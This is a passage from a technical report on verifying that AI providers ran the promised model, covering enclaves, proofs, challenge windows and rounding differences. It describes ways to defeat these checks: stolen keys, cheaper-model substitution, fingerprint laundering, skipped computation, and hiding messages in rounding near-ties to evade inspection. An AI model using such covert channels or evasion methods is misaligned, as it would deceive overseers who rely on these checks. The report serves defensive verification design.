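Evidence may be needed long after the challenge window closes. If someone discovers in June that a signing key was stolen in March, every reply signed in between is in doubt, including those that became final months ago. Chan and colleagues estimate their design's cost using Ethereum's temporary data storage, where the network's computers have to keep data for only about 18 days. Full network traffic is expensive to store even for short periods. Cankaya cites a US rule, rescinded in May 2026, that required federal civilian agencies at the highest logging level to keep it for 72 hours. Keeping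 records longer also lets auditors search them later with better software, which anyone cheating today would have to anticipate.

For the law firm, though, each extra month the provider stores the lease is another month in which someone could steal it, which is a good reason to prove a reply early. Once the firm has a valid proof, it can keep that as evidence and the provider can delete the lease. An optimistic scheme doesn't allow early deletion, because the provider must keep the lease until the last possible challenge.

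### Systems that settle after the reply

In OpenGradient, a network for running AI models, a node also sends its answer straight to the user. Validators then check the evidence and record it on a blockchain that OpenGradient describes as a test network. OpenGradient's *Consensus* says new blocks should appear every 10 seconds, so the delay is much shorter than a seven-day challenge window. OpenGradient's *Design Principles* says the delay still leaves a temporary gap in trust.

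Settlement adds less security than the speed suggests. For language models, the validators check an enclave's signature, which the user could have checked already, and a signature made with a stolen key would pass both checks. OpenGradient's *Verifiable LLM Execution* explains that in the default mode, which groups many requests together, the network doesn't currently verify the signatures on individual replies. The enclave also forwards the prompt to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running the model itself, then signs the reply, so the evidence has the same gap as the evidence from the guardrail that called OpenRouter.

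Base, a rollup for ordinary transactions, comes closer to a layered check. Whoever proposes a result must post a bond and supply either an enclave's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof. Others can add a second proof, or challenge the result with proof material of their own, before the contract settles it. Later evidence can contradict earlier evidence, which OpenGradient's settlement of enclave signatures doesn't allow. Base has an easier task than an AI service, because its transactions are public and its computations give the same result on every machine.

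### Acts that an audit cannot undo

A late audit can show that a reply was wrong, identify the provider responsible and lead to the loss of its bond, but it can't reverse what someone has already done because of the reply. How much checking a customer should wait for therefore depends on what they are about to do with the reply.

Acting on a chat reply before its audit is complete usually does little harm. The law firm can read the date, check it against the lease and draft a letter while the evidence is still provisional. If a challenger overturns the reply on the third day, the firm has lost an hour's work. But notice to the landlord may be impossible to withdraw, so the firm should wait for final acceptance or have a lawyer confirm the date independently before the client gives notice.

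A benchmark run suits late auditing much better. An outside evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions, collect the signed replies, and withhold the score until the provider has supplied proofs for a random sample of them. If a proof fails, the evaluator can discard the run without further consequences, as long as nobody has acted on the score early. If a company releases a model because it appeared to pass a safety test and the audit fails a week later, the company can withdraw the model, but it can't undo what users have already done with it or, if it published the weights, recall the copies they downloaded.

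Payments are the hardest case. Alves and colleagues argue that verification is most valuable when a reply triggers an irreversible action, as with trading bots and prediction markets. In their scheme, a committee that finds a reply wrong replaces it with the right one. This works well for a prediction market, which can hold the winnings until the challenge window closes. A trading bot can't wait that long. If it has already bought the shares, the committee can correct the record of what the model said but can't undo the trade.

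Chan and colleagues propose matching the checks to the value at stake, with no proof for a one-cent question and a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. Their algorithm would have to change, because it proves only one reply in each batch it selects. Even if it selected every batch, most of the trades would still go through on the hardware's signature. The contract would also have to hold the money until it had verified the proof.

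In 2025, waiting for a proof would have taken hours. With FlashProve, proving and checking a 1,024-token reply takes a total of about 26 seconds if the agent uses the integer version. A person paying an invoice would hardly notice the delay, but it is too long for some trading.

If even a half-minute wait is too long, the designer can limit how much the agent may spend based on replies that have only been provisionally accepted. With a cap of $500 a day and a seven-day challenge window, a provider with a stolen key could misdirect at most $3,500 before the first false reply's window closed. This limit holds only if someone successfully challenges that reply and the contract then stops the agent's payments.

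## Splitting one computation among the layers

In the design by Chan and colleagues, every check covers the whole reply, so an audit can catch what the hardware missed. The same is true when challengers rerun the model in enclaves, or when several complete checks vote. Other designs split a single run so that each layer checks only its own part. This can save a lot of work, but the reply is reliable only if every layer works correctly, because no layer rechecks another's part.

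### Handing matrix products to an untrusted GPU

In 2018, neural networks ran slowly inside enclaves. Intel's SGX enclaves had 128 megabytes of protected memory, while the image-recognition network VGG16 needed about 550. An ordinary GPU ran such networks at least 50 times as fast as an enclave did. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) showed how an enclave could use a GPU without trusting it. The enclave sends each matrix multiplication to the GPU, checks the answer, and computes the steps between multiplications itself. For VGG16, those steps are only about 1.5% of the computation.

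To check that the GPU's result *C* equals *AB*, the enclave uses the random test described earlier, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave draws a random vector *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*).

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. The enclave draws *r* = (2, 3) and computes *Br* = (28, 38), then *A*(*Br*) = (104, 236). But *Cr* = (104, 239), so the enclave rejects the answer.

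A correct product always passes. If *C* is wrong, then *D* = *C* − *AB* has some non-zero entry *d*, say in column *j*, and the check misses the error only if *Dr* is zero. The entry of *Dr* in the same row as *d* is *d* times *rⱼ*, plus terms that don't involve *rⱼ*. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one value of *rⱼ* makes the entry zero. If the enclave draws each entry of *r* uniformly from a set of *s* values, the chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/*s*, and *k* independent checks reduce it to at most 1/*s*ᵏ. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks each layer twice, so the chance of missing an error is about one in a trillion per layer. For a 50-layer network, the chance that any wrong result gets through is less than 1 in 22 billion.

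The GPU must not have access to *r* when it returns its answer. If it had access and *r* were (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second. The changes cancel because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0, so the wrong product passes the check. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), the trusted module therefore fixes the claimed *C* before it draws *r*.

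For *n* by *n* matrices, the check takes 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. When *n* is 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion, or 1/1,365 as many. The time saved on real hardware is proportionally smaller, because GPUs are much more efficient at large matrix products than at multiplying a matrix by one vector. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten repetitions of the check, run one vector at a time, took 3% to 12% as long as the matrix multiplication itself when *n* was 16,384 or more. Based on the number of multiplications alone, they would have taken under 0.2% as long. Packing the ten vectors into one matrix made the check six to seven times faster on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

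Slalom reduces the work further by doing part of the check in advance. A model's weights stay the same between requests, so the enclave can choose a secret vector *r* for a weight matrix *W* and store the product *Wr*. When the GPU later returns *y* as the product *xW* for an input *x*, the enclave checks whether *y*·*r* equals *x*·(*Wr*). This takes one multiplication for each number in *x* and *y*, and the enclave no longer has to hold *W*. For VGG16, the memory the enclave needed fell from 550 megabytes to 36.

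Most of the networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested ran 6 to 20 times as fast as they did wholly inside the enclave. VGG16 had the largest speedup, at 20.3 times. MobileNet, which is designed to minimize the arithmetic in each layer, ran only 3.6 times as fast, or 6.4 times in a variant that made the check easier. The method works on whole numbers, and converting the networks to use them lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

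The enclave can also hide the input from the GPU. It adds a random mask *m* to *x*, receives (*x* + *m*)*W*, and subtracts *mW*, which it computed beforehand. Each mask can be used only once. With masking and checking together, VGG16 ran 10.7 times as fast as in the enclave alone. The GPU still has access to the weights, which doesn't matter if the provider owns both the GPU and the model, but means a secret model can't be run on GPUs rented from a stranger.

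Slalom requires the same trust as an enclave on its own, except that side-channel attacks are a greater threat to correctness. These attacks infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use, and they mainly threaten privacy when an enclave is used alone. In Slalom, an attacker who learns *r* can also make wrong products pass the check.

### Language models, and GPUs with enclaves of their own

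This kind of split works less well for language models than for image networks. In the attention step, a language model computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a 6,000-token prompt produces 36 million scores for each attention head in each layer. Slalom's enclave would have to receive all these scores, apply softmax and send the results back. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves softmax on the GPU and has the enclave check it.

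They tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on Intel's newer enclaves, called TDX. With a 6,000-token prompt, their system produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a Slalom-style split. When generating 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style split and 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast as running everything in the enclave, so for long replies the Slalom-style split was slower than no split.

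Generating text causes another problem because the model produces one token at a time, so each product is a matrix times a single vector. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Freivalds' check then saves nothing, because multiplying the matrix by *r* takes as long as the original product. Slalom avoids this multiplication by storing *Wr*, but *Maverick* notes that the secret *r* leaks as requests accumulate. The leak comes from wrong answers, since each rejection rules out some values of *r*, while correct answers always pass and reveal nothing. An enclave could therefore draw a new *r* after every rejection, but it would have to read all the weights again each time.

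Maverick uses an error-correcting code instead of the secret. The code spreads a single wrong number across many positions, so testing a few random positions will very probably reveal it. Anyone can prepare the coded weights in advance, and the checker doesn't need an enclave. In one test, an ordinary laptop received and verified 7 to 15 tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4.

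The law firm could check replies this way only if its model's weights were public. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that an auditor can't run Freivalds' check with only a commitment to the weights, because the auditor has to multiply the actual weights by *r*. The firm should also expect lower speeds than in the test, because Llama 4 uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas a model like Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them. The server can also read the lease in this mode. Maverick has another mode that hides the prompt, but it requires an exchange of messages for every product, so it is practical only over a very fast connection.

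Some GPUs now have enclaves, which slow a model only slightly, so a provider with enough of these GPUs has little reason to split the work. Chen and colleagues see a use for splitting in smaller data centres with a mix of cheaper GPUs that have no enclaves. Splitting could also let a provider do more with a limited supply of trusted GPUs. Merbaum and colleagues tested a trusted H200 GPU that masked its inputs and sent most of the work of a 72-billion-parameter model to an untrusted one. The trusted side took only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. Splitting also suits a customer who trusts the processor's enclave but not the GPU's.

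### Proving the secret part and leaving the rest to challengers

*opp/ai* splits the model into sections, each of which takes the previous section's output as its input. The provider proves some sections in zero knowledge and publishes the others, which challengers can rerun.

The main question is where to split the computation. The paper's leading example is Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that companies adapt by training a small set of extra weights, called LoRA weights, in its attention layers. The provider would prove only the layers that contain these weights. This split makes sense because challengers don't have the LoRA weights and so can't rerun those layers, but anyone can rerun the rest of the model, so it doesn't need a proof.

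The time and computation a proof takes depend almost entirely on the share of the model that the provider proves. On a small network for recognising digits, one proof system took 36 seconds to prove 16% of the model and just over three minutes to prove all of it. *opp/ai* assumes that proving a model takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, so proving 5% of a model would take about 50 times as much computation as running the whole model.

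A customer has to wait for every proof and every challenge window, and a wrong reply can be accepted if the proof system is flawed or if no one challenges it. Combining the two methods therefore gives weaker evidence than a proof of the whole model, but it takes less computation.

The cut also leaks information. Challengers need the values that enter and leave each public section, so anyone can see what goes into a secret section and what comes out. If the secret section were a single matrix with 4,096 inputs, an attacker could solve for it exactly from 4,096 independent pairs of input and output. One long prompt could supply them all, because each token passes through the matrix separately. Real attention layers are harder to reconstruct because they mix tokens and round their values, but an attacker still has much more information than the final output alone would provide. A designer who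 wants to protect the weights should therefore prove a few long sections and avoid isolating a single matrix.

*opp/ai* accepts that an attacker could copy a secret section after enough paid requests, and relies on the price to prevent it. Its formula for the cost of an attack multiplies the price per request, the number of requests needed per unit of model size, the size of the model, and (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that the provider proves. If the model is entirely secret, *p* is 1 and the formula gives a cost of zero, so the last factor should probably be *p*.

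Prompts are even more exposed. In a demonstration on a face-recognition network, an attack reconstructed recognisable photographs from the outputs of the first few layers. *opp/ai* therefore protects only the weights, which makes it unsuitable for a confidential lease.

The case for this design was strongest when nobody could prove a large model in full. *opp/ai* estimated that a proof for the main part of Stable Diffusion, with 860 million parameters, would take more than four years and 17,775 terabytes of memory. FlashProve now handles a far larger model. Merbaum and colleagues put its proving time at 58.8 seconds on an H100 for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. That is several times slower than Pogorelec reports, perhaps because of different hardware or batching. Even at that speed, a provider that wants to keep its weights secret can prove the whole model without publishing any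 intermediate values.

Splitting could still save money for a provider with a lot of traffic. At the ratio Song gives for full proofs, proving 5% of the model would take only about four or five times as much GPU time as reading the prompt.

### Proving only selected slices

*DSperse* (Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the provider leave parts of the model without any cryptographic check. The provider divides the model into slices and proves only the most important ones, such as the slice that computes a bank's final risk score. Audits, repeat runs or financial incentives have to cover the rest.

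They tested this on LeNet-5, a small image network that they cut into five slices. With one proof system, a single proof of the whole network took 479 seconds, while proving the five slices separately took 163 seconds in total. The first two slices took 155 of those seconds. With a faster proof system, slicing only reduced the time from 9.8 seconds to 8.9.

Proving only the last three slices, which take little computation to prove, would not show that the provider ran the whole model. A proof of a slice shows only that a given input leads to a given output, and the provider can choose the input. Suppose the provider proves only the last few layers of the 405-billion-parameter model for the law firm's request. It could train a small model to imitate the values that normally reach those layers, and run that instead of the earlier layers. It could also choose the date it wants the firm to see,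 and search for values that make the last layers produce it. The proof would be valid in both cases.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest proving the part of a self-driving car's software that decides on emergency braking. If an unproved slice outputs that the road is clear, the provider can prove that the braking module responded correctly to that output by not braking.

Even proving every slice doesn't verify the whole computation, because DSperse has no cryptographic link between slices. A provider could prove the first slice on one image and the second on another, unless somebody checks that each slice's output is the next one's input. The timings above don't include this check. A designer can add the link by having the provider commit to the value at each boundary and requiring the proofs on both sides to refer to the same commitment. If proving every slice takes too much computation, the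 provider can commit to all the values first and then prove only randomly chosen slices. *Seal, Then Sample* describes such a system for models of up to 70 billion parameters, which always proves both ends of the chain and a random selection in between.

Selective proofs work best when the unproved slices are public and small enough for the customer to run. The customer computes the input to the secret slice, the provider returns the output with a proof, and the customer checks the proof and finishes the calculation without having to trust the provider at any step.

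### Running the prover inside an enclave

Designers can also place one layer inside another, usually to get different properties from each. Allen and colleagues divide these properties into integrity (nobody has tampered with the computation), confidentiality and availability.

Phala, a company that offers enclave hosting, points out that a zero-knowledge proof hides data from whoever checks the proof, but not from the prover. A company that hires an outside service to generate its proofs therefore has to reveal its private data to that service. Running the prover in an enclave keeps the data hidden from the service, as long as the hardware is sound. The hardware only has to protect privacy, because the proof shows that the computation was done correctly.

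Succinct's *TEE Private Proving* describes a service of this kind in private beta. The customer encrypts the data and sends it to an enclave, which runs the program, then generates and releases the proof. Before sending the data, the customer has to check the enclave's attestation and confirm that only the enclave holds the key to the encrypted connection. Otherwise, someone running an ordinary server at the same web address could read the data.

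For the law firm, the enclave would have to contain both the model and the prover, because both handle the lease. That is now feasible, since *Sable* puts FlashProve's needs at about 260 gigabytes of main memory, and Chen and colleagues say current enclaves can protect up to terabytes of memory. The GPU would also need an enclave, because it works on the same data.

An enclave can't hide information that the proof reveals. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one discloses a little about the computation. If a provider used them with secret weights, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights, even if a perfectly secure enclave generated every proof.

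*INTCC* (2026) also describes generating a proof in an enclave, but for a different purpose. The enclave's software records a trace of its own run and proves that the trace followed certain rules about where data may go. The proof doesn't cover whether each step happened as recorded, because the attestation is supposed to establish that.

### Checking an attestation inside a proof

The law firm's computer can check an attestation in milliseconds, but checking it in a smart contract is very expensive. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* explains that the contract has to read a chain of certificates and verify signatures of a kind that Ethereum has not traditionally supported. Someone can instead check the attestation on an ordinary computer, generate a proof that the check succeeded, and send only the proof to the contract. datachainlab's *zkDCAP* does this for Intel's enclaves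 by running the checking program in a zkVM, a system that can prove ordinary software was executed correctly.

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification* reports that checking an Amazon cloud enclave's attestation with a zero-knowledge proof takes about 260,000 units, down from 63 million. An Ethereum upgrade had increased the gas charged for some operations so much that, according to Espresso Systems, rollups could no longer check these attestations directly.

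Privacy is another reason to use a proof. The certificates in an attestation can reveal a machine's cloud region, which a provider may want to keep secret. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests proving that two attestations agree and that the certificates belong to an approved cloud company, without revealing the certificates. This is still a proposal, and it depends on cloud companies publishing the lists the proof would need.

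### Proving only the disputed step

In an optimistic check, a proof can replace the contract's own execution of the disputed step. Conway and colleagues suggest this as an improvement to opML. If a proof can cover *m* steps, the parties can stop narrowing the dispute when *m* steps remain, so a computation of *N* steps takes about log₂(*N*/*m*) rounds instead of log₂ *N*. For a billion steps, a proof that covers a million of them cuts the rounds from 30 to 10. If the parties also compare nine intermediate points in each round instead of one, three rounds are enough.

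This speeds up only the dispute. Challengers still need time to rerun the model and object, so the challenge window can't shrink to zero, although Conway and colleagues say confirmation could become almost instant.

With current provers, *m* could be as large as *N*. The provider would then answer a challenge by proving the whole reply, and the parties wouldn't need to narrow the dispute. A human arbitrator or the firm's own computer could check this proof, but it is too large for a smart contract, so on a blockchain it still makes sense to narrow the dispute first.

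A referee can sometimes rerun the last step instead of requiring a proof. In disputes over training, *Verde* (2025) has the referee rerun a single operation of the network, which takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication of rerunning a whole training step. Proofs require exact arithmetic, so they can't settle a disagreement between two honest parties whose floating-point runs rounded differently. *TAO* (2025) handles this case by checking whether the disputed result lies within the largest error that rounding could cause. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using error levels measured in practice.

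### What is lost when one layer fails

The table shows what each of these nested designs loses if one of its two layers fails and the other holds.

| Design | If the inner layer fails | If the outer layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prover inside an enclave | Correctness: a wrong reply can have a valid proof, though the prompt stays private | Privacy: the operator can read the prompt, but still can't prove a wrong reply |
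| INTCC's proof inside an enclave | Compliance: a run that broke the rules can pass | Privacy and compliance: the operator can read the data and prove that an invented trace followed the rules |
| Attestation inside a proof | Correctness and privacy: a stolen key can sign a false report, and the proof will be valid | Correctness: the contract can accept a report that no chip signed |
| Proof of one step inside a dispute | Fair settlement: the dishonest party can win, and the honest one loses its bond | Correctness: if nobody challenges a wrong reply, it stands and nobody asks for the proof |

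A customer can strengthen the first design by also requiring the enclave to sign the reply. The customer then accepts a wrong reply only if both the hardware and the proof system fail.

Putting an attestation inside a proof lowers the cost and, in some designs, hides the location, but it can't make the evidence for a reply any stronger, because it adds a second way to fool the contract. Automata Network lets users choose between a direct check on the blockchain and proofs from several systems. A contract that handles a lot of money could require proofs from two of those systems, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to fool it.

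The first two designs are easy to confuse because a provider could describe either as "a proof generated in an enclave". If someone steals the hardware key, the first design's proof still shows that the promised model produced the reply, but INTCC's proof shows nothing. A customer should therefore ask what the proof establishes and which facts it relies on the hardware for.

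## Making every layer check the same computation

A layered scheme works only if an honest reply passes every layer, but it often fails one because the layers compute different functions. The enclave typically runs the 405-billion-parameter model in floating-point arithmetic on one type of GPU, the prover proves the computation of an integer version of the model, and a challenger reruns the model on whatever GPU it has. All three can work correctly and still get different replies to the law firm's question.

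### Why the same model gives different replies

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer has to round after almost every addition. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Both orders are valid. Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 twice to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

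In Llama 3.1 405B, most numbers in a matrix product are sums of 16,384 terms. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and combines the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces what determines the order of these additions. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the circuits for matrix arithmetic, called tensor cores, add eight products at a time to a running total. Other chips group the products differently. The order also depends on the kernel (a small GPU program), which software picks according to the library version and the shape of the matrices. That shape depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so other customers' traffic can change how the firm's numbers round.

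These tiny differences can change which words a language model picks. Suppose its two best candidates for the first word are "The", with a score of 12.003, and "Under", with 12.002. A rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order. One run then writes "The tenant may leave on 1 March", and another writes "Under clause 14, the earliest date is 1 March". Each word the model picks becomes part of its input for the next, so the two runs have different inputs from the second word onward. The replies will have different hashes even if both are right.

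A model's replies can still vary when random sampling is turned off, so that the model always picks its top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this variation both in hosted models and in models that people run on their own hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software can also give different replies on different GPUs.

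Rare differences add up over a long reply. If two runs have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing different tokens at each position, they will agree on a whole 500-token reply about 61% of the time, but less than 1% of the time if that chance is 1 in 100.

### An honest provider that fails the audit

In FlashProve's tests, the committed model was an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. The proof also assumes deterministic decoding, so a reply generated with random sampling may differ from what the proof covers, Infobae notes.

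Ticong reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The researchers scored these replies without running the full cryptographic check. A single mismatch fails a whole reply, so the result doesn't show that the two versions of the model differ much, let alone that anyone committed fraud. But if the 192 replies are typical, fewer than 1.6% of such replies would match at every position, with 95% confidence.

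Other provers have the same problem. Song reports that the fixed-point model in *Seal, Then Sample* agreed with a 32-bit floating-point version on the top token about 85% of the time. If the mismatches were independent, even a 20-token reply would match in full only about 4% of the time.

Chan and colleagues' design would therefore penalise honest providers under a strict-equality rule. If the contract picks a floating-point reply for an audit, the provider can't prove that the committed integer model produced exactly those words, so it loses its bond. With a 1% audit rate and a $1,000 bond for each reply, an honest provider whose replies never match would lose $10 per reply on average. A provider that served the 70-billion-parameter model would lose the same amount, so the bond would give neither provider a reason to be honest.

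Failed proofs also leak information about hidden values inside the model, because whether a provider can prove a particular reply depends on those values. Song shows that any failure rate above zero lets an observer learn something about them after enough queries. Forgiving an occasional failure would let the honest provider keep its bond but wouldn't stop the leak.

The most direct solution is to prove the floating-point computation itself, but this takes far more work because the proof has to include equations for aligning exponents and rounding at every step. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token, would take 33.87 hours in floating point. The integer version took 95.46 seconds. For all 48 blocks, that is about 67 days compared with 76 minutes. FlashProve is much faster than either, but it also relies on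 integers.

### Serving the integer version

*Sable* concludes that a proof system needs an exactly defined integer function and that the server must run that same function. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding. If the computer in the earlier example stores numbers as whole tenths, it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 and gets 1,008 in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. Virani's AZR takes this approach, using one fixed-point standard (whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point) for all its layers. The enclave, the prover and the challenger can then require identical results on any hardware, so a cheat cannot pass off a wrong result as a rounding difference.

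With an integer version, customers get a different model from the one the developer trained and probably tested. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the version it was run on. Ferrara tested several open models at different levels of compression. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions, but about a quarter of their open-ended answers contained unprompted stereotypes. Ferrara is less certain that heavier compression makes this worse, so the study doesn't show how much an integer version would change a model's behaviour. Evaluators should therefore test the integer version itself, and the provider should advertise it as a separate product.

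A prover can also convert only part of the model to integers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes how the company Attestable proves softmax and other non-linear operations in floating point but converts matrix products to 8-bit integers. This may bring the proved model closer to the original. But matrix products make up most of a language model's arithmetic, so a provider that computes them in ordinary floating point would still fail a strict comparison.

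### Fixing the order of the additions

If the scheme doesn't need a full proof, the provider can keep floating point and make the rounding repeatable. One way is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. Cankaya cites earlier work in which this reduced throughput by about 20%, so a provider would need 25% more GPUs for the same traffic. But the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek reports that, for its V4 models, the overhead is minimal across its kernels and negligible for generating text. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection to batch invariance, at least for providers that can build or adopt such kernels.

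These kernels don't give the same results on different types of GPU. Verde addresses this with a library of reproducible operators, which fix the order of addition across hardware. Song reports that the library slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. The slowdown compared with a production system could be larger, because providers usually serve large models on tensor cores in number formats shorter than 32 bits, and software can't change the order of addition inside a tensor core.

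The provider can also leave its software unchanged and record the run settings, as Cankaya's audit scheme requires. In Cankaya's tests on Nvidia GPUs with two common inference programs, repeated runs with the same settings gave identical bits, even on A100s from two cloud companies. The number of other requests in the batch often changed the result, but their contents never did, so the log can omit those contents and takes only about a kilobyte for a 500-token reply.

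The exception was a kernel for some integer-compressed weights. Its parallel threads added to the same total in whatever order they finished, which changed from run to run. Switching to a different kernel solved the problem for Qwen 3 8B, the affected model.

The challenger may not need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding decision of four Nvidia GPU types. It includes a 4-gigabyte table of the hardware's results for exponentials. The tests included a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Emulating a whole reply from a much larger model would probably be too slow, but a dispute narrowed to one operation requires far less computation.

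Even if the provider records the conditions, it could run the same request at several batch sizes and send the reply it liked best, and the record for that reply would be accurate. This wouldn't save any computation, so it matters only if the provider wants to influence what the customer reads.

### Accepting small differences

Another approach is to allow for rounding and reject only larger differences. The checker should feed the provider's reply into the model one token at a time, rather than write its own reply and compare the two texts, because one early change would make the rest differ. At each position, it can compare its internal values with the provider's and check whether the provider's token was the top choice or close enough to it. If "The" and "Under" scored 12.003 and 12.002, a checker with a tolerance of 0.005 would accept either.

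The tolerance is hard to choose. If every rounding error in a sum of *n* terms pushes the result in the same direction, the total error can grow in proportion to *n*. In practice, errors go both ways and partly cancel, so the typical total grows more like the square root of *n*. For 16,384 terms, the worst case is about 128 times the typical error. *TAO* found that the theoretical limits were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the errors it measured for language models and similar networks on four types of GPU.

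Worst-case limits never reject an honest result, but they leave room for attacks. In tests on Qwen3-8B, attackers who stayed within these limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time. They never succeeded against the measured limits, even after the researchers tripled them. The measured limits protect the customer only if most of the committee applying them is honest. *TAO* added only 0.3% to response times on Qwen3-8B, but it is designed for models with public weights. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, so a provider that serves a model in a shorter format would have to measure its own limits.

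Song builds rounding tolerances into a proof. The provider runs its normal floating-point software and commits to the values that enter and leave each operation. For each sampled operation, the proof recomputes the result from the committed inputs and checks that the committed output is within the rounding limit. Because each check uses the provider's own inputs, errors from earlier layers don't accumulate. On a 4-billion-parameter model, capturing the values reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, depending on the batch size and the length of the text.

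In Song's tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks from matrix products and expert sub-networks failed. This puts the failure rate below about 1.6 per million blocks, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, an honest reply that the prover checks at 315 points could fail up to about once in 2,000 times, while Song's target is once in a million. Supporting that target by testing alone would take roughly a billion blocks without a failure. Song relies instead on a mathematical argument that honest replies pass whenever the GPU software keeps to its stated rounding limits. A provider should confirm that the software keeps to those limits before putting up a bond.

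Allowing for rounding differences gives a provider more room to cheat than it might seem, even apart from the share of bad computation that Song's thresholds allow. When a model reads a long lease, most earlier tokens have almost no weight in a given attention calculation, so leaving them out changes the result by less than rounding does. Song estimates that a provider could skip 12% to 15% of the computation this way at 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number for each attention calculation lowers those figures to 6% to 8% and 19% to 37%. These are upper limits, because they assume that the provider can tell in advance which tokens to skip.

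Ties cause a similar problem in models that send each token to only a few of their expert sub-networks. If several experts have the same score, the checker has to accept any of them. When Song replaced one expert for a single token, the check caught only 11.5% of the swaps in one model and 38% in another. Swapping experts of equal size saves no computation, but it could let a provider influence the reply.

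### Fingerprints of internal values

Challengers can check a reply with less computation if the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal values with it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) encodes the largest values from the model's final layer in 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,024-token reply. The checker runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

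However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the promised model processed the text. A provider could have the 70-billion-parameter model write the reply, run the 405-billion-parameter model over it once, and send a genuine fingerprint from that pass. Song calls this laundering. To prevent it, the checker must also confirm that the promised model would have generated those tokens. DiFR, another method Song describes, can do this by giving the checker the random seed. It distinguishes 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly.

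FlashProve's alternative scoring policy has the same weakness. It allows tokens that aren't the integer model's top choice, within limits the user sets. Ticong points out that passing this test doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the limits are loose enough to pass most honest floating-point replies, they may also pass many replies from a smaller model in the same family.

A well-chosen tolerance is good enough for the law firm, because a provider that only wants to save money needs to skip a lot of work. But Cankaya warns that a rival state under inspection could use unexplained rounding differences to hide messages in replies or conceal extra computation. If 1% of the positions in a reply are near ties where the provider can choose either token, a 1,000-token reply can carry 10 hidden bits, and a million replies a day can carry 1.25 megabytes. Smuggling out a model with 405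 billion parameters at that rate would take many centuries, but a single reply could carry a short instruction.

| Remedy | Checks that can then agree | Main cost | What a cheat can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integer version | Enclave, proof and challengers | A different model, which needs its own evaluation | Nothing in the rounding |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Enclave and challengers with the same GPU type and software | About 20% of throughput in earlier work; little in DeepSeek's | Nothing in the rounding |
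| Reproducible operators | Enclave and challengers on any supported GPU | 58% to 98% slower in 32-bit arithmetic | Nothing in the rounding |
| Recorded conditions | Enclave and challengers with the same GPU type or an emulator | One number per pass, plus a record of the setup | A choice among batch sizes |
| *TAO*'s limits | Enclave and challengers | 0.3% more latency; a committee for some disputes | Small changes, mainly where two tokens nearly tie |
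| Song's limits | Enclave and sampled proof | 1% to 13% of throughput on a small model, plus proving | Skipped attention to low-weight tokens; swaps between tied experts; anything below the thresholds |
| Activation fingerprints | Enclave and challengers | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; one pass by each checker | Text that a cheaper model wrote |

If a scheme uses FlashProve for its audits, the provider should serve the integer version of the model from the start. If challengers do the auditing instead, recording the conditions allows an exact comparison with the least overhead. Tolerances suit providers that have a mix of GPUs or want proofs without changing how they serve the model.

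### Tying the evidence to one run

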